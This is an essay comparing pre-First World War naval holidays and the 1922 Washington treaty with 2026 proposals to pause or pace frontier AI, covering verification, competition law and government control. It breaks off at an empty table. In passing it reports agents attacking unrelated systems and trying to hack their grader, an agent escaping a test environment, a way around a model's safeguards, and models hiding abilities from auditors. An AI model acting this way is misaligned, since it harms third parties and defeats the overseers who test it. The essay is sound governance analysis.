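On 18 March 1912, four days after Grey offered Germany a promise of non-aggression, Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that Britain and Germany could slow the race without any promises by skipping a year. If Germany started no capital ships in 1913, Britain would start none either. He called this a holiday and repeated the offer twice before the war.

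### Three offers in nineteen months

The holiday was one half of a rule for Britain's response to German shipbuilding. Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* records that Churchill promised to keep a lead of about 60% in dreadnoughts while Germany followed its existing naval law, and to build two ships for every one Germany added to that law. He worked out the British response for the next six years.

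| German ships over six years | British ships | British ships per German ship |
|---|---|---|
| 12, under the existing law | 21 | 1.75 |
| 14 | 25 | 1.79 |
| 15 | 27 | 1.80 |

Germany would fall slightly further behind by building more. Churchill promised that Britain would respond to German reductions too. He expected Germany to start three ships in 1913 and Britain five. If Germany dropped its three, it would save between £6 million and £7 million, and Britain would drop its five, which he said was more ships than the German navy could hope to sink in "a brilliant naval action".

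The plan needed no treaty. Britain normally waited for Germany to start building ships before starting its own, and it could keep waiting. Germany would not have to publicly accept an inferior fleet, and Britain would not have to promise neutrality.

On 26 March 1913 Churchill widened the offer to every country. He argued in *Mr. Churchill's Statement* (Hansard) that a warship's value depends on the ships it may have to fight. A 30-knot ship, he said, has no more advantage over a 27-knot ship than a 20-knot ship has over a 17-knot one, but it may cost twice as much. He compared the great powers to half a dozen manufacturers who replace all their machinery every year without selling or earning more. He asked whose interests would suffer if nobody started a capital ship for twelve months.

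The Reichstag had already approved the three German ships of 1913, so it was too late to stop them. Maurer, a historian at the US Naval War College, describes the new terms as four British ships for two German ones, all due to start in 1914. Churchill made the offer for the last time in Manchester on 18 October 1913. He said it would save Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years, or £3 million for each ship.

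### Why Germany refused

Germany did not officially answer the first offer. Wilhelm sent Churchill a polite message saying that a holiday was possible only between allies. In 1913 Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag that he had received no formal proposal, while his government was privately asking Grey to keep the subject out of public speeches. Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee in February 1914 that he knew of the idea only from the newspapers, and that Germany would reject even an official proposal.

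One German worry was that a year without orders would put shipyard workers out of a job and cause unrest. Britain had less to fear because its builders also had foreign customers and, as Churchill told the Commons in 1913, its yards were too congested to keep up with the ships already on order. A year without new orders would have let them catch up.

Germans also objected that other navies would keep building. Churchill had reserved the right to respond to any "dangerous development elsewhere", and Germany had to consider France and Russia. His 1913 offer to all nations answered this objection in principle, but it also meant that any one of them could undermine the holiday by continuing to build.

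The objection that a freeze would keep Britain ahead is harder to judge. In August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service and Germany had 17. Adding the five British and three German ships that the holiday would have cancelled brings the totals to 34 and 20. The ratio is 1.7 either way, but Britain's lead is 14 ships with the additions and 12 without. Churchill himself had said in 1912 that navies compare themselves by percentages in peacetime and by subtraction in war, and by subtraction the holiday would have reduced Britain's lead by two ships.

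But the holiday would also have helped Britain, as Churchill's own speech shows. Britain had many more pre-dreadnoughts than Germany, and they lost value every time Germany launched something better. A holiday would have kept them useful for longer. It would also have held Germany well below the two thirds of British strength that Tirpitz wanted, so he had good reason to be suspicious of the proposal. But building more ships was unlikely to get Germany there either, because Britain could afford to build ships in response.

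Maurer's evidence suggests that Tirpitz was at least as worried about politics at home as about Britain. The Social Democrats, who opposed a bigger navy, had become the Reichstag's largest party in January 1912, and successive treasury secretaries wanted to cut the naval budget. In 1913 Tirpitz complained that the Reichstag's mood was "not now so unfavorable" to a holiday. If the navy gave up its new ships for one year, he might never get the money back.

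### Did Churchill mean it?

Many people in Britain thought the offer was for show. Lord Esher, a well-connected adviser on defence, said Churchill was "playing to the radical gallery", meaning the Liberals who wanted to spend less on the navy. King George V agreed with the Kaiser that Churchill should drop the subject. Eyre Crowe thought any arms negotiation with Germany was dangerous. In the Commons on 31 March 1913, the Conservative Bolton Eyres-Monsell called Churchill's position undignified. He suggested that Germany had already answered with a plan to spend an extra £4 million on an air fleet (Hansard, 1913). Churchill asked whether he really thought the Germans had drawn up the plan in the five days since the speech.

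Churchill's private letters support both readings. In August 1912 he wrote to a newspaper editor that Britain would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". In May 1914 he told Grey and Asquith that he did not expect agreement, and mentioned the strong feeling at home about naval spending. A German refusal would help him defend his budget. Yet the same month he wanted to go to the Kiel regatta and talk to Tirpitz in person, but Grey stopped the visit. Besides the naval holiday, Churchill had planned to discuss smaller battleships, fewer warships concentrated in home waters, and mutual inspections to reduce spying.

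Maurer believes the offer was genuine and blames Germany for its failure. He is probably right that Churchill would have kept his word, because Parliament would have been glad to save the money. Churchill's motives mattered less than they would have in a treaty, because Germany could have tested him by not starting its ships and watching the British yards. If Britain had started building anyway, Germany would have fallen some months behind, and Churchill would have lost the support of much of his own party.

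### The ten-year holiday of 1922

A much larger naval holiday succeeded after the war. By 1921 the German fleet was gone, and the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build warships. All three had reason to resent the cost. Britain was heavily in debt to the United States, Congress was reluctant to finish the huge naval programme it had approved in 1916, and Japan's navy was taking about a third of the national budget.

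The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by listing the ships he wanted each country to scrap, including many still under construction. Five governments signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. It stopped the building of capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions such as two new battleships for Britain, and limited the size of each fleet.

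| Country | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

Japan had wanted 70% of the American total and settled for 60%, partly because American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and knew how far it would go. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it much harder for either to fight near Japan. In a separate treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect each other's Pacific islands and to consult in a dispute. That treaty replaced Britain's alliance with Japan, which the Americans disliked. Nine countries also signed a treaty on China's independence and equal access to its trade.

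The biggest difference from Churchill's plan was that the strongest builder made a concession. The United States could have outbuilt everyone in the 1920s but accepted equality with Britain. In 1913, Britain had offered to stop building ships while keeping its full lead.

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not the number of cruisers a navy could have. All five countries began building cruisers of the maximum size. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit for the total. The London treaty of 1930 capped the cruiser totals of the three largest navies and extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the system, and the old limits lapsed when the holiday ended.

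### What AI companies proposed in 2026

In its report *When AI Builds Itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause frontier AI. The report's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

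Anthropic would stop only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" stopped on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). It warned that if one company stopped alone, the others would race ahead, and it likened the problem to nuclear arms control (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, 2026). It also promised research on the systems that a credible slowdown would need.

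In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that evaluated them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

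He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, without halting training. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress. Governments would help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones.

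Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it to study the models. He says a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these risks from them. The benefit of a naval holiday did not depend on how the navies used the time, since a year without new ships would have saved money anyway.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) goes further on law than Anthropic had in June, proposing American legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But it calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas Anthropic had wanted the option of a temporary pause.

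In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty for breaking the rules.

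| Proposal | What would stop or slow | Who has to take part | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churchill, 1912 | New capital ships, for a year | Britain and Germany | Each watches the other's yards |
| Washington, 1922 | New capital ships, for ten years | Five navies | Governments notify each other |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, temporarily | Several labs in several countries | Still to be designed |
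| Amodei, September 2026 | The speed of progress | One company at first, then others and governments | Evaluators inside each company |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Models above an agreed capability | All frontier labs | Not named |

The AI proposals are vaguer than Churchill's, which specified the eight ships that would not be built. Anthropic and Amodei cite arms control and bank supervision as precedents, but do not themselves compare their proposals to the naval holiday.

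### Stopping alone or on condition

Anthropic fears that a company which stops alone will be overtaken. A long public argument about this fear began with *Against SURA*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, explains it as the view that people at a company recklessly building dangerous AI should leave at once and tell governments and the press why.

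Alexander opposes this strategy but not pauses in general. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about safety. According to Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, Alexander wants to keep a "plan C" open in case both fail. The careful companies would build powerful AI as fast as possible, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before a careless competitor caught up. Buterin objects that in practice this is the same as a plan to dominate everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also opposes the plan but thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, since Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

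Irving (2026) replies in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped trying to make its models more capable. It moves the staff to safety research and products instead of dismissing them, and it starts training again if nobody else stops. Because the company acts alone, it can define the pause to suit its own teams, then adapt the definition as others join.

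This limits what the company can lose. If it is six months ahead and stops for three, it resumes with a three-month lead even if nobody else pauses. Losing those three months matters, but it is very different from leaving the field to careless rivals for good. Plan C also depends on having some lead left at the end, so the two men disagree partly about whether to use the lead early or late.

The alternative is to promise to stop only if others do, and Anthropic made such a promise in June. Irving argues that companies will not necessarily find this easier. A company that makes such a promise has to decide when its condition has been met, using ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

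Churchill made a conditional promise too, but his condition was easy to check. Britain could see whether Germany had started its ships before spending anything on its own. He could also let Germany move first because British yards built faster. An AI company that waited for proof that all its rivals had stopped might never get it.

At least one AI developer has already paused unilaterally. In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment, and it says this came at "a real competitive cost". The pause was a response to an accident, so it is weak evidence of whether rivals would join a pause meant to persuade them.

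### Whom would a freeze favour?

Churchill called his naval holiday an "appeal of strength striding on in front", and Amodei also made his proposal from a leading position. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University in Shanghai makes a similar point in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before the June report, at a valuation close to $1 trillion. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, called the companies' coordination a cartel, according to Niall Ferguson's *AIpocalypse Now* (September 2026).

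These suspicions resemble the German ones and are just as hard to dismiss. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would give developers time while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He also wants to keep the export controls on China. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan was for both countries to slow down while the United States kept its advantage in chips.

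But as with Churchill, a party that stands to benefit can still make a good offer. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay, according to Karpf, although their companies were behind Anthropic. The leader's offer is better judged by what it gives up than by its motive. Anthropic has accepted outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, which means giving up some secrecy but very little of its lead.

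Who gains also depends on how negotiators write the limit. Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Under a common limit, the leader gets there first and has to wait while the others catch up. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers a simpler rule, that nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. If each company had to stay at its own current level, their order would not change. The common limit is closer to the Washington Naval Treaty, in which the strongest builder accepted equality, while holding each company at its current level is closer to the naval holiday Churchill proposed in 1913.

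A common limit would stop the leader first, so followers are more likely to accept it than leaders are. OpenAI's recent progress in pretraining has been very fast, and if it leads on that measure, the limit its chief scientist has proposed would stop OpenAI before its competitors.

### What to count

Battleships were large, expensive and few, so they were easy to count, but the best unit of measurement was not obvious. In 1913 Churchill explained his budget in "Dreadnought months", the number of ships under construction multiplied by the months of work on each. He counted 146 for the previous year and 134 for the new one, at about £100,000 each. A naval holiday would have stopped only new ships, so both navies could have continued with dozens of Dreadnought months of work on old orders. Negotiators at the Washington Naval Conference chose tonnage, but the treaty did not limit the number of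 cruisers, so navies began to compete in those.

Pachocki argues that most of a model's ability comes from learning to predict a very large amount of text, so perplexity, which measures prediction, tracks progress across the whole field. Perplexity is also a single number. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could quite easily assemble one set of texts for testing every company's models.

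Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes them. The first is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which is easiest to see in four OpenAI models that Anthropic scored on its internal scale.

| OpenAI model | How well it predicts text | Anthropic's capability score |
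|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to worsen the score without making the model worse. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that can never produce the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but others are subtler. If a company trains its model to predict several words at a time, it may be unclear whether the company is cheating or just doing research.

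The cruisers best illustrate his third objection. If companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and says that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Cruisers were weaker than the battleships they replaced in the competition, but a perplexity limit might push companies towards the more dangerous method.

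Ivanov concludes that such a limit could at most about halve the speed of progress, if the leading closed models behave like the open-weight ones he studied. At that speed, a year under the limit would bring just over six months' worth of normal progress, a delay of just under six months, though the delay could be anywhere from three months to nearly eight within the range of his estimate.

Some of that saving could disappear afterwards. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could use them all at once when it ended or someone broke it. Churchill made a similar point about ships in 1912, when he told the Commons that a battleship benefits from every advance in naval science until the navy signs the contract and fixes the design. The ships built after a holiday would therefore have been better than the ones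 it cancelled. This hardly mattered for a navy trying to save money, but an AI limit is meant to keep capability from outrunning safety, and a sudden jump in capability at the end could undo part of the benefit.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, as a standard that companies could improve later, and would like it to cover research on training methods too. Besides perplexity, Kaplan suggests tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The Washington experience supports the broader list. But each extra measure gives the parties something else to argue about. The 1927 conference broke down over cruisers, even though five governments had earlier agreed on battleships.

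### How to see a breach

Churchill's plan needed no inspectors, because battleships were hard to hide and British yards built them much faster than German ones. Dawson had seen a German keel from the ice at Danzig without getting into the yard. If Germany had secretly started a ship during a holiday, Britain could have discovered it a year later and still finished its own ship first or at about the same time.

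Other breaches would have been less visible. Germany could have stored gun mountings during the holiday, as Grey had feared in 1909, then used them to build faster afterwards. The Washington treaty had no inspectors either, and relied on each government to report the size of its new ships. Italy's Zara-class heavy cruisers exceeded the limit by more than 1,000 tons. The British learned this when one, the Gorizia, needed repairs at Gibraltar in 1936.

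Unlike a battleship under construction, a training run may be hard to identify from outside, because the data centre may look much the same when it is serving customers. Satellites can find the building and estimate its electricity supply, so a ban on new data centres would be fairly easy to check. A ban on training a certain kind of model would be harder to check, because the same chips can switch between permitted and forbidden work within hours.

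Outside auditors would have to work inside AI companies, as Amodei proposes. Larsen and colleagues say auditors would read the training algorithms, examine the data, and try to bring out abilities that a company had deliberately hidden. The equivalent in 1909 would have been letting a British attaché study Krupp's designs as well as count its guns. American companies may accept such inspections from an evaluator they trust, but Chinese and American laboratories seem much less likely to accept them from each other.

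The Internet Governance Project, a research group that opposes a pause, argues that all such plans fail because the United States, China and other powers would not trust each other enough to stop or to open their most advanced systems to foreign inspection. Even if inspectors caught a large country cheating, it adds, nobody could force that country to comply. The group has tried to promote an international body to identify the sources of cyberattacks, and found that persuading rival states to commit was harder than designing the body.

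The point about force is weaker than it sounds, because nobody could have forced Germany to observe a naval holiday either. The only penalty in Churchill's plan was the knowledge that Britain would start building again if Germany did. This kind of enforcement works if the honest side can catch up after it discovers a breach. Britain had about a year to spare. An American company a few months ahead of its nearest competitor has much less, and if AI begins to speed up its own development, a cheat could gain more in a few weeks than the others could make up. Annual visits by evaluators would then be of little use, which is a good argument for Amodei's idea of having evaluators work inside the company all the time.

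## Navies and companies as the parties to a race

Churchill could offer to cancel five battleships because his government ordered them, paid for them and would have owned them. An American president who offered to cancel five frontier models would be bargaining with private companies' property.

### Who orders, who pays and who owns

In Britain the Admiralty drew up each year's programme, the cabinet argued over it and the House of Commons voted the money. In Germany the Imperial Naval Office wrote the navy laws and the Reichstag passed them. Britain's state-owned dockyards at Portsmouth and Devonport each started roughly one capital ship a year, and private yards built the rest to Admiralty designs. A private yard that thought the navy had ordered too few ships could complain, but it could not enter the race by building more itself.

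| | Naval race | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the programme | A naval ministry | Each company |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, and lenders to the state | Investors, lenders and customers |
| Who builds | State dockyards and private yards | The companies, mostly with other firms' chips |
| Who owns the result | The navy | The company |
| Who uses it | The navy | Almost anyone who pays, at home or abroad |

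Ferguson describes two AI races that reflect this division, one between companies and one between states. He lists nine constraints on them, from the supply of lithography machines to public anger about data centres, and points out that American regulation is not among them. He also thinks that American companies would have less need to behave ruthlessly if the superpowers competed less fiercely. That seems doubtful, because OpenAI and Anthropic want the same customers and investors and would keep competing for them if China dropped out. Competition between companies more plausibly intensifies competition between states, because each new American model gives Beijing something to catch up with, whether or not Washington wanted the company to release it.

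### What the arms firms could do

An arms firm had few other uses for a workshop that made gun mountings, so a year with few naval orders hurt its business. This gave Mulliner of the Coventry Ordnance Works a motive for his warnings about Krupp. Some German firms went much further. In 1913 the socialist Karl Liebknecht told the Reichstag that Krupp's Berlin office had bribed officials for confidential information. He also revealed that a German machine-gun maker had asked its agent in Paris to plant a newspaper story that France was doubling its machine-gun orders, presumably so that Germany would buy more.

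Men also moved between the firms and the navy. The three men who ran British warship design from 1885 to 1924 had all worked for Armstrong. Reginald Bacon, Dreadnought's first captain, left his post in charge of the navy's guns in 1909 to run the Coventry works.

But the firms did not decide how many ships Britain built. Three years passed between Mulliner's first warning and the programme of eight ships.

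Firms had more freedom abroad. By 1910, Armstrong and Vickers had each built a dreadnought for Brazil. Argentina then ordered two from American yards and Chile ordered two from Armstrong, so British exports helped start a second naval race in South America. The British government could still intervene, and as war approached in the summer of 1914, it seized two nearly finished dreadnoughts that British yards had built for the Ottoman Empire. Ordinary Ottomans had donated money for the ships and were furious. Their government, which had already signed a secret alliance with Germany, joined the war on Germany's side that autumn.

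Arms firms also had reason to fear limits on warship building. Three American shipbuilders paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the Geneva naval conference of 1927, where he worked against an agreement. The public found out two years later, when Shearer sued the firms for unpaid fees. The conference might well have failed without him because of the dispute over cruisers.

### Did companies invent the race with China?

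AI companies do much of their persuading in public. Transformer describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought in January 2025 to tell President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Other companies have used China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the same argument against a California bill that would have required safety tests. OpenAI's AI policy proposals to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times, including in support of looser copyright rules.

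One episode resembles the machine-gun maker's letter. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch.

Yet officials had their own reasons to worry. China's 2017 AI plan immediately alarmed American defence circles. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, asked technology companies to work with the military. The chip controls of October 2022 came out a month before ChatGPT, and several of the officials behind them had studied AI at research centres before joining the government.

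The industry and the government were not entirely separate, since Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission that in 2021 urged Washington to spend more and tighten controls. But the chip controls are hard to attribute to company lobbying, because they cost Nvidia sales and Nvidia has fought them. Anthropic, however, wants them tightened.

American officials have also used the same fear of China to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration cited it as a reason to keep American chips out of China. David Sacks, as President Trump's AI adviser, argued that America would win if the world, including China, ran on American technology. The companies probably had more influence on Washington's response to the fear than on the fear itself.

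### American government control in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the American government had little control over frontier AI and did not want much more. In March the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. The government's testing centre had a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a top laboratory earns.

On 2 June President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of AI models (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in the review authorises compulsory licensing. OpenAI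 said the same week that it would take part (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is the version with more safeguards, meant for general use. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had used national security export controls. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, treats this use of them as unprecedented.

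In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

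The controls lasted 18 days. In late June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, after a Commerce Department review, the government lifted the restrictions on both Mythos and Fable (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

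On 4 August the leading companies agreed to a fuller framework at the White House. The government did not publish it, so the known details come from people familiar with the talks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a "national-security risk", but neither term is clearly defined. It appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. During a review, the company's own employees may have only limited access to the model. If so, the framework could slow research as well as sales, because companies use their unreleased models to build the next ones.

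On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, both on "super intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed working with companies instead of regulating them. The administration had also drafted an order for a self-regulatory body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

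By mid-October the August framework was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. This seems fair, because although the reviews are legally voluntary, every company has seen Anthropic lose its best products overnight. Bove adds that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with Anthropic's plan to go public.

In both the June directive and the seizure of the Ottoman ships, a government stopped a private firm from delivering a powerful product to foreigners, though nobody seems to have compared the two. Britain gained two battleships, while the United States gained nothing it could use and American customers lost the models too.

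### The Pentagon as a customer

The American military buys AI much as navies bought guns, but it has less control over what it buys. Ferguson cites press reports that Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's Maven system together analysed data for American operations in Iran, where the Pentagon says it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. He thinks the reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's contribution but still frighten America's adversaries.

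Vickers had no say in how the Royal Navy used a ship once the navy had paid for it. Anthropic still owns the models it sells access to, so it can set conditions on their use. It refused to let the Pentagon use them for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". The government could penalize the company for refusing, but this did not give it the models on its own terms.

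### Beijing and its companies

China's leading models also come from companies, and Beijing has more power to direct them. Since 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. It also made companies get permission before buying Nvidia's H200 chips.

Beijing does not seem to be using this power to race toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan mentions AGI only as something to "explore". The government also has not gathered the country's compute in one place, which a state-led AGI project would need. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while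 Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

An American who hears that "China" is racing may be hearing about the ambitions of a few companies. Chinese observers could make the same mistake about the United States, and the White House has encouraged it by announcing that it wants to dominate AI. A secret Chinese government programme would leave few traces in published plans, but it would need a great many chips, which are harder to hide.

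### Who can stop the spending?

Dreadnoughts made money for Vickers and Armstrong but not for the governments that bought them, so Tirpitz had to slow down when the Reichstag would not raise more taxes. AI companies can pay for the next model partly out of what the last one earns, so investors and customers decide whether to continue, instead of a parliament.

Whether AI will earn enough is uncertain. Ferguson considers forecasts that four large technology companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. A 10% return on $9 trillion would be $900 billion of profit a year, which he says would take about $2.7 trillion of revenue. At the same return and profit margin, $4 trillion of investment would need about $1.2 trillion of revenue. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that frontier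 models can earn back their cost. A new version can arrive within months, leaving a company little time to recover the cost of the old one, and Chinese open-weight models hold prices down.

Companies will have to slow down if investors lose patience, but investors respond to profit, and a dangerous model can be profitable. Members of the Reichstag were no better informed about the danger of war than investors are about the danger of AI, but they could vote against the fleet because it risked war.

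### Treaties need domestic law

A government that owns its warships can obey a naval treaty by not ordering any more. But private yards might still have built oversized battleships for other countries, so the Washington treaty of 1922 banned such sales. Britain passed a law that year requiring a licence to build a warship.

An international agreement on AI would depend almost entirely on domestic law, which can take a long time to pass relative to the pace of AI. The chemical weapons treaty, which also affects private industry, came into force in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the law that let international inspectors into American chemical plants until October 1998, eighteen months later.

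A president who wanted to act quickly might try to use existing powers. The June directive took effect within hours, but it dealt with foreigners' access to finished models, and it is far from clear that export controls could stop an American company from training a new model with American staff. Beijing could probably instruct its companies faster. The Chinese would have reason to doubt that Congress and the courts would let a president keep his word. Britain had the same doubt about the German government and the Reichstag in 1910. The Americans would have to wonder whether Beijing was enforcing the rules it had announced.

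### Pauses and competition law

Companies could slow down without a treaty, and no competition law prevents one company from pausing by itself. An agreement between competitors to slow down is legally riskier, because the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and American courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to produce less.

Good intentions may not be a defence if AI companies agree not to train a stronger model. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court replied that people cannot legally defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The AI companies would be making a similar claim. In 1969 the government also sued the American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and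 they settled. Their motive was the opposite of the one behind a safety pause, but the case shows that an agreement to delay a technology can break the law even if it does not fix a price.

Ferguson wants all the companies to sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He also asks whether Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos to more than 50 organisations so that they could protect their software, is the start of self-regulation or a cartel. Under competition law, sharing safety tests is much easier to defend than agreeing to slow down, because it leaves each company free to compete. Companies would be safer agreeing to slow down if they had Congress's permission. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also gives government-sponsored voluntary agreements some protection from competition law, though using it for a pause would be new.

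Ferguson's agreement would also cut off some of the revenue that pays for training. It would not stop a company from training stronger models and keeping them to itself or selling them to the government.

### What if governments took over?

Some Americans want the state to own the companies. Schneier and Sanders propose that the United States consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they cannot survive in the market, because their work would still be valuable to the public. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies without rescuing their owners. Adam Thierer opposes both state ownership and central control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and observes that people have called for them in every major technological revolution.

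Nationalisation would remove some obstacles to a pause. The US government could stop its own laboratories without suing anyone or rewriting competition law, and it could promise China a limit that it could enforce. If the government also stopped selling the models, AI would be much more like the dreadnought, because taxpayers would bear the cost and Congress would have to vote the money.

Public ownership does not remove the motive to exaggerate a threat. Governments ran the naval race from start to finish, and Tirpitz's naval ministry had its own press office to win support for the fleet.

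A government takeover of AI companies would leave fewer competitors, but perhaps more hostile ones. In the simplest case of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, two governments with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as five companies with an enmity of 0.4, because the number of teams multiplied by their enmity is 2 in both cases. Greater enmity could therefore cancel out any safety gained from having fewer competitors.

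An American government takeover of AI development would also give China a strong reason to start a national project of its own. Beijing can currently regard much of American AI as a commercial business, and it has not concentrated its compute for such a project.

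## Britain won the naval race and war still came

A government that took over its AI companies would do so to win the AI race. Britain won the naval race by about 1912, but it still went to war with Germany two years later.

### The balance in 1914

| | Britain | Germany | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
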